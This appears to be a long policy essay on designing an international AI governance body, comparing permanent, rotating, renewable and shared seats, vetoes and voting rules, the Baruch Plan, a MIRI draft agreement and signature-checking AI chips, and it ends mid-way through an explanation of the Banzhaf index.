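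The UN Security Council's list of permanent members has become a poor guide to power. Germany and Japan were enemy states in 1945 and India was under British rule, but all three now have larger economies than Russia, France or the UK. Kenya's president, William Ruto, complained to the General Assembly in September 2026 that five nations have "a permanent power that the other 188 do not", according to ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026). The world's stock of AI compute is growing so quickly that a list of permanent members for an AI group could be out of date within a few years.

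None of the UN Security Council's five permanent members has left the UN in eight decades, a much better record than the League of Nations had. Permanent seats can't fully explain this, because each of the five also has a veto, which protects it from decisions it strongly opposes.

### Why let seats rotate?

Rotation gives more countries a share in decisions that affect them. Africa has about 1.6 billion people but no permanent seat on the Security Council, so its three seats there are all elected. ABC News reports that in September 2026 Botswana's president, Duma Boko, asked for developing countries to have a "meaningful voice" in AI standards and pointed out that they supply many of the minerals used in the technology.

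Rotation may also make decisions easier to carry out. The High-level Panel observed that the Security Council depends on soldiers, money and political support from states outside it, and that its narrow membership reduces those states' support. Countries that had sat on an AI group, or expected to, might be quicker to admit its inspectors.

New members bring information too. The United States and China would know most about how developers train frontier models, but the first signs of harm may appear in an Australian government portal or a Kenyan bank. A government that has dealt with such a case can tell the group whether an alert arrived in time and whether anybody understood it.

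But rotation gives most countries very little time in a seat. Five of the Security Council's ten elected seats are filled each year. If the 188 states without permanent seats took equal turns, each would serve one two-year term about every 38 years. In practice, Japan has won election twelve times, while dozens of countries have never sat. A seven-seat AI group with two permanent members would be more exclusive. If its other five seats changed every two years, the remaining 191 UN members would need 76 years to serve one term each.

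Rotation also doesn't necessarily make members accountable to the countries that elect them. Uniting for Consensus, a group of twelve states including Italy, Pakistan and South Korea, opposes new permanent seats and wants periodic elections, which it says keep members answerable to the rest of the UN (United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026)). But a two-year member of the Security Council can't stand for re-election immediately, so voters have no early chance to reward or punish it, as they would if terms were renewable.

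### What is a rotating vote worth?

A short term may also tempt a member to sell its vote while it has one. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, tested whether developing countries receive more aid when they sit on the Security Council. They used 5,425 observations of US aid from 1946 to 2001 and 4,041 of UN development aid from 1960 to 2001, each covering one country in one year.

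A simple comparison of members with non-members would mislead, because countries that get elected may be more important to donors anyway. Kuziemko and Werker therefore compared each country with itself in other years, and allowed for worldwide changes in aid and for regional trends. Their basic equation, leaving out the control variables, is:

ln(aid) = country effect + year effect + regional trend + β × member

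"Member" is 1 when the country sits on the Council and 0 otherwise. For US aid, β was 0.466, so membership was associated with a 59% increase (e^0.466 ≈ 1.59). That would be about $16 million more a year for a country that normally received the sample average of $26 million. For UN aid, β was 0.075, an increase of 8%.

The 59% estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold, and the 8% estimate isn't distinguishable from zero. The results by type of year are more persuasive. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the UN and the Security Council. Members got essentially no extra US aid in the quietest years, but in the most newsworthy years they got nearly 170% more aid from the US and 53% more from the UN. This pattern is hard to explain by the kind of country that gets elected,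 because countries campaign for seats years ahead and can't know whether a war will break out during their term.

The timing fits as well. US aid was at its usual level the year before a country was elected, rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term and then fell back. If donors had merely learned more about the country's needs, the aid should have lasted. Most of the increase in UN aid seemed to come through UNICEF, the UN children's agency, over which the US has long had great influence.

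The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. Many countries received no US aid in some years, and Kuziemko and Werker entered these zeros as $1 so that they could take logarithms, which makes a move from nothing to a small grant look like an enormous increase. They found similar results when they left those years out. In a 2004 draft, they put the effect in a typical important year at 77% for US economic aid and 42% for UN aid, so the estimated size depends a good deal on what one counts and how.

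A larger gap in the study is that it shows aid followed membership, but not that members changed their votes. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* links US support to members' voting records from 1960 to 2015. Allies that voted with the US tended to receive aid directly. Countries less popular with American voters were more often rewarded with loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which attracted less attention in the US. This supports the vote-buying explanation, though governments may also reward friends that would have voted the same way without a reward.

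Members of an AI group could offer each other more than aid in exchange for votes. The US government can grant or refuse export licences for chips, and both the US and China could offer cheap access to models. A country with a two-year seat and a half-built data centre would be open to either offer. Publishing the votes would let citizens see how their government voted, but it would also let a buyer check that the government had voted as agreed. A secret ballot would make the bargain riskier for the buyer, but would hide each government's position from the countries it represents.

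Permanent members can sell their votes too, but a rich permanent member needs the money less and has to live with its reputation for longer. Temporary members are also vulnerable to threats. Yemen, then a temporary member of the UN Security Council, lost US aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91.

### Between permanent and rotating

A longer term with the right to stand again is the most common compromise. A member has time to learn the work, and the others can still vote it out. In 1926 diplomats considered an informal version, promising Spain and Brazil support for re-election. A report in Utah Digital Newspapers said this would make the two countries "virtually" permanent members. Any renewable seat could become virtually permanent if nobody stands against the holder.

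In December 2004, the High-level Panel offered the UN two models for enlarging the Security Council from 15 to 24 seats. Both would have given six seats each to Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Europe, and the Americas, and neither would have created a new veto. Model A added six permanent seats and three two-year seats. Model B added eight four-year renewable seats and one two-year seat, but no permanent ones.

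| Region | Existing permanent seats | Model A: new permanent | Model A: two-year | Model B: four-year renewable | Model B: two-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Asia and Pacific | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Europe | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Americas | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 13 | 8 | 11 |

Whether Model B would have been more open than Model A depends on how often its four-year members won re-election. Over twelve years, Model A would have had 84 openings, made up of six new permanent seats and 78 two-year terms. Model B would have had 66 openings for two-year terms and up to 24 for four-year terms, or as many as 90 in total. If the eight four-year members had always won re-election, it would have had only 74.

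The panel wanted the Assembly to prefer states that contributed most to the UN. For permanent and four-year seats, it suggested favouring states that ranked in the top three in their region for regular budget payments, voluntary contributions or peacekeeping troops. An AI group could copy this by counting technical staff, access to data centres and money for inspections, which would let a country with little compute qualify.

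Governments adopted neither model. Germany preferred Model A because it hoped for one of the permanent seats, according to DW's *UN Reform Targets Security Council*. In 2005 it campaigned for new permanent seats with Brazil, India and Japan as the Group of Four (G4). The African Union insisted that new permanent members also have the veto, while the Uniting for Consensus group opposed any new permanent seats. The G4's draft never came to a vote.

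Later proposals have mostly changed the length of the term. Liechtenstein's *Elements for a General Assembly resolution* (2010) suggested six seats with renewable terms of eight or ten years. PassBlue's *Security Council Reform* (2025) suggested ten renewable five-year seats.

States can also share a seat. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc of 14 states in these negotiations, wants a rotating seat for small island countries from different regions, but hasn't yet worked out how the seat would operate. *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges* (Wang, 2025) proposes replacing the ten rotating seats with 16 "permanent associate" seats for the G20 members that don't already have a permanent seat. The African Union and the European Union would each hold one of these seats and cast a collective vote. A shared seat represents more countries without enlarging the body, but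 its holders must decide how to vote when they disagree.

### Security Council reform in 2026

The same arguments returned in 2026, when the two diplomats chairing that year's negotiations on UN Security Council reform, from Kuwait and the Netherlands, proposed "fixed regional seats". The Council would gain six or seven seats for the major regions, and the General Assembly would elect states to them for longer, renewable terms. The chairs hoped for more continuity and institutional memory without giving up elections, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations meeting on 19 May. Amani Africa's *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation (IGN)* adds that the Council would have at most about 22 members and would review the arrangement periodically.

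Countries that want permanent seats criticized the proposal. India called it an attempted upgrade of the elected seats. The L.69 group of 42 developing countries said that the Global South had not waited 80 years for "hybrid formulas", according to New India Abroad's *India rejects proposal for third category of UNSC membership*. China, by contrast, described the idea as innovative. African governments presented their own model in April, with at least 26 seats, including new ones in both the permanent and elected categories.

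By July the G4 counted 119 states in favour of adding both permanent and elected seats to the Security Council. That is a majority of the UN's 193 members, but a Charter amendment needs 129 votes and then ratification by all five permanent members. On 28 July the General Assembly carried the talks over to its next session (United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026)). India's representative noted that the talks had already gone through 17 cycles. allAfrica's *Brazil, Germany, 2 Others Back Permanent African Seat On UN Security Council* (2026) reports that G4 ministers supported a permanent African seat in September, but governments had still not begun to negotiate a text.

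Most of the states that had spoken wanted reform, but it was no closer than in 2005. The founders of an AI group will be much freer to choose the type of seat than their successors will be to change it.

### Seven seats over ten years

In a seven-seat AI group, the arrangement closest to the Security Council's would give the United States and China permanent seats, while five regional seats would change hands every two years. The countries are only examples.

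| Regional seat | Years 1–2 | Years 3–4 | Years 5–6 | Years 7–8 | Years 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa | Egypt | Ghana |
| Asia and the Pacific | Japan | India | South Korea | Singapore | Australia |
| Europe and Canada | United Kingdom | France | Canada | Netherlands | Germany |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil | Mexico | Chile | Colombia | Barbados |
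| Middle East | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Turkey | Qatar | Jordan |

Suppose inspectors report in year 3 that a widely used American model has a dangerous flaw in its safeguards. The US, China, Nigeria, India, France, Mexico and Saudi Arabia read the report and agree on a remedy. In year 9 a similar flaw appears in another model, but Ghana, Australia, Germany, Barbados and Jordan now hold the five rotating seats. If these new members can't read the old files, they must rely on the US, whose company was at fault, or China, its main rival, to tell them about the first case.

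Opening the files would solve this problem but spread the secret. By year 9, 22 governments would have had access to the secret, counting every government that had held a seat since the report. If each had a 1% chance of leaking it in any given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 20%, compared with about 7% for seven governments.

If all seven seats were permanent, the members might be the US, China, the UK, France, Japan, South Korea and India. All of them would have read the year-3 report and could compare the two flaws immediately. But no country in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East would have held a seat in ten years, and none could expect to get one.

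If all seven seats rotated every two years and no country served twice, 35 countries would have a turn over ten years. The US and China would each sit for only two of those years, and both might be absent in year 3. If a flaw were found in an American model that year, the group would discuss it without the government best placed to make the company fix it.

Renewable terms are a compromise between permanent and rotating seats. In one such arrangement, the US and China would sit permanently, India, the UK and Brazil would hold renewable five-year seats, and the African and Middle Eastern seats would rotate as in the table. If voters re-elected all three renewable members after year 5, five of the seven members in year 9 would remember the first flaw, but only the US and China would if Japan, Germany and Mexico replaced them. An election that improves representation can therefore remove most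 of the group's institutional memory, and voters may not know enough about its confidential work to weigh that loss.

With shared seats, the five countries in each row of the table would hold one seat jointly for all ten years. They would take turns voting but employ one permanent office, whose staff could remember year 3 even if the voting country's officials did not. But if each office sent every report to all five of its countries, 27 governments would see the group's secrets from the start.

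| Form | Countries that sit in ten years | Members in year 9 that read the report in year 3 | Governments with access by year 9 if newcomers can read old files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven permanent seats | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Two permanent, five two-year | 27 | 2 | 22 |
| Two permanent, three five-year renewable, two two-year | 15 to 18 | 5 if all three win re-election, 2 if none does | 13 to 16 |
| Seven two-year seats | 35 | 0 | 28 |
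| Two permanent, five shared by groups of five | 27 | 7, through the shared offices | 27 |

A few rules could reduce the problems rotation causes. In the schedule above, five newcomers arrive every second year. If the group instead used Cecil's method of electing some members each year, it could replace two in one year and three in the next, so that some elected members always had a year's experience. It could also let newly elected members watch its meetings before their terms begin, as the Security Council does for three months. To protect old secrets, technical staff could write a summary of each past case and show newcomers the full report only when a current decision depended on it. Barbados could then learn in year 9 that the first remedy had failed, without being told how to exploit the flaw.

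## Who should be able to block a decision?

A permanent seat guarantees a state a vote, but the state can still be outvoted. A veto prevents that, which is why the great powers insisted on one in 1945 and why the United States and China would probably demand one in an AI group. A veto also causes deadlock, and how much depends mainly on how much its holders disagree and on what applies by default when they fail to agree.

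### Five states and one cap

Suppose five states are setting a cap on the compute used in a single training run. State A wants 10^24 FLOP, B and C want 10^25, D wants 10^26 and E wants 10^27. Each state prefers whichever cap is closer to its own choice, measured in factors of ten. The existing cap stays in force until enough members vote to change it.

If every member has to agree, no existing cap from 10^24 to 10^27 can be changed. At 10^26, for example, A, B and C want a lower cap and E wants a higher one, so E blocks any cut and A blocks any increase. These two states block each other throughout the range. A cap outside the range can still be changed. If it were 10^28, all five members would agree to lower it to 10^27.

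Now suppose four of the five votes are enough to change the cap. If the cap is below 10^25, four states (B, C, D and E) want a higher one, so they can raise it. If it is above 10^26, four states (A, B, C and D) want a lower one, so they can cut it. From 10^25 to 10^26, neither side has four votes, so the cap stays where it is.

Under a simple majority rule, three votes are enough to change the cap. B, C, D and E would raise any cap below 10^25, and A, B and C would lower any cap above it. The cap therefore settles at 10^25, the middle preference.

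The voting rule doesn't fully determine the result when a cap can move. If four votes are needed and the current cap is 10^27, states A, B, C and D would all vote to lower it to 10^26. They would also all vote for 3 × 10^25, because it is closer to D's choice than 10^27 is. Whoever drafts the proposal can decide which of the two caps the group adopts.

Adding a member can widen the deadlock. Suppose a sixth state, F, joins and wants 10^28.

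| Votes needed to change the cap | Stuck range with five states | Stuck range after F joins |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10^24 to 10^27 | 10^24 to 10^28 |
| All but one | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| More than half | Only 10^25 | 10^25 to 10^26 |

Even majority voting now leaves a stuck range, because six states can split three to three. If F had wanted 10^25 instead, none of the ranges would have changed. Under unanimity, a new member can widen the stuck range or leave it unchanged, but cannot narrow it.

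It also matters who holds the veto. If the five states decided by majority but A and E each had a veto, any cap from 10^24 to 10^27 would be stuck, exactly as under unanimity. If only B and C had vetoes, the result would be the same as if nobody did. Founders who want to limit deadlock should worry less about how many states have vetoes than about how far apart those states' preferred caps are.

In *Part III* of a series on AI chips that could enforce international rules, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that if every state in a group has to approve a new restriction, the most risk-tolerant one decides how much risk the whole group accepts. A larger group is likely to include a more risk-tolerant state.

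The model leaves out bargaining over other issues. E might accept a lower cap in exchange for chips or access to another member's models. Russia made a similar argument for its UN veto in the General Assembly, saying that the veto should push Security Council members to compromise. But a state that expects something in return for its consent also has a reason to object more than it otherwise would.

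### Why great powers insist on a veto

At the San Francisco conference that founded the UN in 1945, the great powers could present their veto as an improvement on the League of Nations, where any Council member could block action. They kept a veto mainly because they would have to carry out the Security Council's decisions, possibly with their own armed forces. In a joint statement, China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States argued that the permanent members could not be expected to take on such an obligation through "a decision in which they had not concurred". *Living with the Veto* (2026), published by the independent research organisation Security Council Report, adds that the League had faltered without the United States, and that the veto was meant to give the major powers a stake in the UN's success.

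Smaller states objected that the veto violated the equality of sovereign states, and some warned that a fixed list of privileged members would not adapt to changes in power. They had little leverage. Tom Connally, a US senator in the American delegation, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his copy of the draft.

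The argument about carrying out decisions applies well to a training cap. If the other members outvoted the American or Chinese government, they would depend on that government to enforce a cap it had opposed. The alternatives would be sanctions or force against a nuclear-armed state.

The same reasoning supports a veto much less strongly when a decision requires nothing of the objecting state, such as a decision to warn a third country about a dangerous AI agent. It also doesn't justify using a veto to protect friends. Since casting its first UN veto in March 1970, the United States has used the power more than any other permanent member, most often to block decisions it considered harmful to Israel.

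### The Security Council veto in practice

Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine of the Security Council's 15 votes for any decision. Unless the decision is procedural, the votes in favour must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Permanent members therefore cannot veto procedural decisions, such as adding an item to the agenda. In 1945, however, the great powers also claimed a veto over whether a disputed question was procedural. An AI group could avoid that argument by listing its procedural decisions in advance. If the list included hearing from an affected state, neither the United States nor China could prevent a country in Australia's position from describing an incident to the members.

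Read literally, Article 27 of the UN Charter seems to require all five permanent members to vote in favour. In practice, the Security Council does not count a permanent member's voluntary abstention as a veto, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. A permanent member can therefore let a resolution pass without endorsing it. China has often abstained when Russia alone cast a veto. An AI agreement that requires "consensus" should specify whether an abstention counts as consent, because the governments least willing to support a restriction publicly might still tolerate it.

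The Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on proposals for settling it peacefully, although the party may still vote on, and veto, sanctions or military action. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Since 1960 members have very rarely abstained under this rule. The Council has no independent referee to decide who is a party to a dispute, and an AI group would need one if it wanted to stop a member from judging its own breach.

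From 1946 to the end of 2025, permanent members of the UN Security Council cast 320 vetoes against 264 draft resolutions and amendments. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of the vetoes, the US 94, the UK 30, China 21 and France 18, and the other two have no official attribution. The UK and France last cast a veto in December 1989. The pace has risen since the Cold War ended, from 30 drafts blocked in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 to 37 in the next ten. These figures understate the veto's effect because governments often give up on a draft, or weaken it, when they expect a permanent member to block it.

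States can also use a veto for purposes far beyond the one that justified it, as the Soviet Union did. Of the 96 vetoes it cast during the Cold War, 37 blocked countries from joining the UN. No Soviet soldier would have had to enforce those admissions, but the Soviet government was worried about the pro-Western majority in the General Assembly.

### Attempts to restrain the veto

Governments can't abolish the UN Security Council veto without the consent of all five states that hold it, so they have tried to make using it more embarrassing. In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast*, a resolution proposed by Liechtenstein and other states. It requires the Assembly's president to convene a debate within ten working days of a veto, unless the Assembly is already meeting in an emergency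 session on the same situation.

The state that cast the veto may speak first but doesn't have to explain itself. So far, every such state has chosen to speak. Britain, France and the United States were among the resolution's 83 sponsors. This was a small concession because Britain and France hadn't cast a veto for more than 30 years, and the Assembly already regularly debated Israel and the Palestinians, the subject of many American vetoes.

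Sources count the debates differently, partly because the Assembly takes up some vetoes in emergency sessions. United Nations University counts 14 debates under the new rule and six more vetoes that led to emergency sessions, for a total of 20. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a page on Security Council procedure, lists 17 draft resolutions and three amendments blocked since the rule began, which also makes 20.

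The debates have given other countries a regular chance to question the permanent members, but they show little sign of having made vetoes rarer. In 2024, permanent members blocked seven draft resolutions, the most since 1986. This doesn't prove that the rule failed, since a Council this divided might have seen even more vetoes without it. The best evidence of a benefit comes from Denmark, which suggested that joint pressure from the ten elected members may have helped the Council reach an agreement after Russia vetoed an extension of cross-border aid to Syria in July 2022. That pressure could have worked without a debate in the Assembly.

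By 2025 many governments wanted further reform of the Security Council veto, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto*. One option, which France and Mexico proposed in 2015, is for the five permanent members to voluntarily and collectively refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocities. France has considered letting the UN Secretary-General identify such cases, on his own initiative or at the request of the High Commissioner for Human Rights or about 50 member states.

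The proposal has 107 supporters, but France is the only permanent member among them. A related code of conduct asks all Council members, not just the permanent five, to refrain from voting against credible drafts aimed at stopping atrocities. It has the support of 130 member states, including Britain and France. China, Russia and the United States, the three governments that still cast vetoes, have joined neither pledge, and neither has had an obvious effect on how the Council votes.

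Under "Uniting for Peace", a procedure the General Assembly created in 1950, nine Security Council members can send a deadlocked issue to the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto the referral. The Council has done this eight times, most recently over Ukraine in 2022. The Assembly can only recommend action, but states sometimes act on its recommendations. In November 2022 it recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe set one up six months later. This was possible because the register didn't need Russia's cooperation. A wider assembly of states could likewise commission a study of an AI incident after a veto in the standing group.

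### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States proposed that permanent members of the UN Security Council should not be able to use their veto to protect themselves or others from punishment for nuclear violations. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented this as part of a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. States that broke the rules would face immediate punishment. In his speech, which appears in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said he was concerned with the veto only in this context.

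Baruch's main argument was that a violation would leave too little time for extended discussion of the response. Once the authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might be able to make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The argument is at least as strong for AI, because a developer could finish a forbidden training run within weeks, and copying the resulting model would take far less time than building a second bomb.

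Diplomats doubted from the start that the Soviet Union would agree. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, which only the United States had. Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, described the proposal to Washington that month.

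Neither side changed its position over the next six months. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on the plan on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed by early 1947. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* attributes the abstention to Soviet unwillingness to give up the veto, although the Soviet Union's stated objection was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

The two major disagreements were over the veto and the order of events. The United States would give up its bombs only after international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. We can't know whether Soviet leaders would have accepted the plan with the veto intact, but they had good reason to expect that a UN majority would side with the United States in any dispute over a violation. China might expect the same from an AI group made up mostly of American allies, and the US government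 might expect to be outvoted in a group where most members wanted cheaper access to American models.

### How the MIRI draft would make decisions

Eighty years later, Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China more power to block decisions than Baruch would have allowed the permanent members. Their two-member Executive Council would act by consensus, so either government could block a new policy, a budget or an amendment to the agreement.

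The technical body, which does the daily work under a director-general, can act on many matters without a Council vote. It can propose changes to technical definitions, decide which training methods developers may use, and order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. But each Council member can veto its decisions. Taken literally, this rule would let the US government cancel an order to pause an American training run.

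In an emergency, the director-general can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the limits on research. If inspectors discovered on 1 March that a new method lets developers reach dangerous capabilities with a tenth of the usual compute, the director-general could lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP that day. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. If either the United States or China refused, the cap would return to 10^24.

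This procedure separates a quick response from a lasting one and gives the two governments a month to examine the evidence. But Article III doesn't specify whether a Council member may use its general veto during the 30 days. If so, a member could cancel an emergency change within hours. The article also doesn't specify whether the director-general may reissue the same change on day 31, which could keep a rule in force indefinitely without the Council's approval.

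The procedure is stricter for individual training runs above 10^22 FLOP, which need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Either side's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. A country must report such a run in advance and give the technical body access to its code and data. Sixteen H100 chips can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the requirement would cover many university projects as well as large companies. To reduce the burden, the technical body could presume approval for activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but either Council member could veto the exemption.

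Inspections of suspected secret sites also need the Council's consensus, so either founder could prevent one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The MIRI draft would give a country 24 hours to open a site after the Council called for an inspection, but sets no deadline for the Council to decide.

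A veto would not necessarily protect a violator from the other side. The draft allows any party, as a last resort, to sabotage or destroy facilities that it credibly believes are being used to develop superintelligence. The Council would review the action, but would presumably need consensus to condemn it. The draft therefore leaves the most serious cases to the judgement of individual governments, whereas Baruch wanted a common authority to punish violations, with no state able to veto the punishment. The draft's approach may be more acceptable to the two founders, but it makes a blocked inspection more dangerous because the next step could be a military strike.

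### What happens when nobody agrees?

The consensus rule suits a group that wants to hold back AI because any government can veto weaker limits, which Scher and colleagues argue makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure. But a government can also veto stronger limits, even as better training methods make a fixed cap less effective.

The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a cap of 10^24 FLOP stayed in place for two years, developers could stay under it and still train models that would have required 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. After five years, the figure would be 243 × 10^24 FLOP. A state that wanted looser limits could get them without winning a vote, by blocking every proposal to tighten the cap.

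Suppose each state in the five-state model cares about the capability of the AI models rather than the number of operations. Every state's preferred cap then falls by a factor of nine in two years. E's falls from 10^27 to about 1.1 × 10^26, and D's from 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25. If the existing cap is 10^26, four states now want a lower one, and a four-of-five rule lets them cut it. Under unanimity, the cap stays at 10^26 because E would still prefer a slightly higher one.

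If a cap of 10^25 already exists, the wait under unanimity is longer. E, the most permissive state, would not accept a cut until better methods had lowered its preferred cap a hundredfold, which would take about 4.2 years if methods improve threefold each year. During the deadlock the existing cap would become looser in effect, and by the end it would permit models that had once needed 100 times as much compute.

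The MIRI draft would slow this drift by restricting research into better training algorithms and more efficient chips. If the restrictions reduced the annual improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold, the same cap would permit 1.7 times as much effective compute after two years, instead of nine times as much. But a single breakthrough could make the improvement much larger. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced compute needs by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The technical body could update its list of restricted research, but the United States or China could veto the update too.

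Under the draft, a deadlock gradually loosens the cap but immediately blocks any otherwise permitted run that needs both countries' approval. China could hold up American medical research during an unrelated trade dispute, and the United States could do the same to China.

Founders could change the first default by making the cap fall each year unless the members agreed otherwise. If it fell by two-thirds a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. At the estimated rate of progress, the most capable permitted models would stay roughly as capable as before. A could then veto E's attempts to restore the old cap, so E would have to offer A something in return for its agreement.

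This arrangement would be too strict if progress slowed. If algorithms stopped improving, the cap would still fall ninefold in two years, and A could refuse to correct it. The group could instead link the reduction to measured progress, but then its members would argue over the measurement.

The worst default for a cautious state would be a cap that expired with no replacement. A would rather accept E's preferred cap of 10^27 than have none, so E could demand that number shortly before the deadline. An expiry date helps restrain AI only if a reasonably strict rule applies afterwards.

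### Narrower vetoes

If the United States and China insist on some power to block decisions, the founders can still limit how they use it.

Under the model's four-of-five rule, two states must object to block a change. The Security Council's record suggests that this would make a large difference. Permanent members have cast 320 vetoes against 264 texts, so at most 56 texts drew more than one veto, and at least 208, or nearly four-fifths, drew only one. Many of those 208 would have passed if the Charter had required two vetoes to block a text, but probably not all, because a permanent member that abstained when an ally was already blocking a draft might also have vetoed it if its vote had been needed.

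A rule that requires two members to object before a decision is blocked needs a fairly large group. With only the United States and China on the council, a proposal would pass unless both opposed it, so either could impose its own proposals on the other. In a larger group, each could block a proposal by finding one ally. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to seek enough votes to block new rules alone, because otherwise the other members could target them, for example by restricting a chip or model that mainly one country uses. A weighted vote could give them that power without calling it a veto.

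Under a **veto only over loosening**, any member could block a higher cap, but three of five could adopt a lower one. In the model, a cap above 10^25 would come down because A, B and C want it lower, and a cap could rise only if it were below 10^24. The cap would therefore be stuck only between 10^24 and 10^25, rather than between 10^24 and 10^27 as under unanimity. The majority could also lower the cap as algorithms improve. After two years of threefold annual progress, A, B and C would vote to cut a cap of 10^25 to about 10^24.

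This rule is attractive to a cautious member, but E could face steadily tighter limits with no power to reverse them. If the majority made a mistake, A alone could block a correction. That danger would be smaller if each cut lapsed after a year unless four of the five members renewed it. Even so, a state that shared E's views and had the world's leading AI companies would have a strong reason not to join.

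An AI group could adopt its inspectors' findings unless every member objects, so that a state under investigation couldn't suppress them. The World Trade Organization uses this rule for disputes. Its members adopt a panel's ruling unless they all agree to reject it, and the country that won is unlikely to agree. Under the previous system, the losing country could block the ruling by itself.

The WTO's experience also shows that one remaining veto can disable such a system. Appointments to its Appellate Body still required ordinary consensus, and the United States blocked them. From December 2019 the body had too few members to hear appeals, so a losing country could leave a ruling unresolved by appealing it. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness, because Article III provides no fallback if the United States and China can't agree on a successor to the director-general, who serves a four-year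 term, renewable once.

Automatic adoption would suit findings of fact better than training caps. If a technical body's proposed cap took effect unless every member objected, the officials who drafted it would have most of the power, because they could choose almost any number between the members' preferences. In the model, C and B would defend a proposed cap of 10^25, but E would defend one of 10^27 just as firmly.

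| Rule | Objectors needed to stop a lower cap | Objectors needed to stop a higher cap | Stuck range in the five-state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto for every member | 1 | 1 | 10^24 to 10^27 |
| Two objectors | 2 | 2 | 10^25 to 10^26 |
| Veto only over loosening | 3 | 1 | 10^24 to 10^25 |
| Simple majority | 3 | 3 | Only 10^25 |
| Adoption unless all object | 5 | 5 | None, but the drafter has wide discretion |

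### Chips that check for signatures

All these rules depend on governments carrying out what the group decides. Aarne and Petrie examine a way to enforce some of those decisions through hardware. Their proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" is a secure processor attached to an AI chip that would check that the chip was following an agreed set of rules. The processor could, for example, prevent the chip from being used in a training run above a cap.

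In the basic design, chips would accept a new set of rules only if every approving state had signed it with a secret digital key. Each set of rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip whose rules had expired would lock, so owners couldn't avoid stricter rules by declining to install them.

Expiry also lets one state threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign any update. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would allow a majority of the approving states to extend the current rules. With five approvers, one could still block a change, but it would take three to force a shutdown. With three approvers, two could shut down the chips of all three, and might use that threat to extract concessions from the third.

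If an extension needed too few signatures, a government could sign a stricter rule in public, then secretly extend the old one for its own data centres while its rivals followed the new one. Chips could report which rules they were running, but their owner might claim that some had been lost in transit. Another possible safeguard is to number every signature and keep each state's key in a device that will not sign two conflicting versions.

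Chips could also return to a basic set of rules instead of locking. These might permit small computations and the use of models already judged safe, but no frontier training. Losing a vote would then harm a state less, so states might be more willing to give up an individual veto. Aarne and Petrie think this would be technically very difficult in early versions, and that major states would probably still refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

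Another option is to let the rules be loosened but never tightened, the reverse of a veto over loosening. This would assure chip owners that nobody could later impose harsher controls. It might make sense if a serious incident had persuaded governments to begin with very strict limits. But a group that started with loose limits couldn't tighten them when new evidence of danger appeared.

If hardware enforced the group's decisions, a state's signature would be more powerful than an ordinary vote, because companies couldn't ignore the result. A security flaw would also become more valuable, because a government that found a way around the rules could train models that its rivals' chips still prevented them from training. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this might discourage states from joining. Their design is still a proposal, so any agreement in the next few years would have to control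 millions of ordinary chips by other means, mainly inspections.

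## How much power would weighted votes give each state?

All the states that hold a veto have the same power to block. Weighted votes allow finer distinctions, because founders can give the largest power 52 votes, a middle power ten and a small state two. But a state with 10% of the votes rarely has exactly 10% of the power. A member with 2% of the votes can have as much power as two others with 49% each, or it can have no chance of changing any result.

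### Counting decisive votes

The Banzhaf index is a common measure of voting power. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf used this approach to show that three of the six members of a county board in New York State could never affect the outcome of a vote. The calculation has three steps:

1. List every possible combination of members and pick out the winning coalitions, meaning those with enough votes to pass a decision.
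2. For each member, count the winning coalitions that would lose without it.
3. Divide that count by the total of all the members' counts.

If d is a member's count in a group of n members, then:

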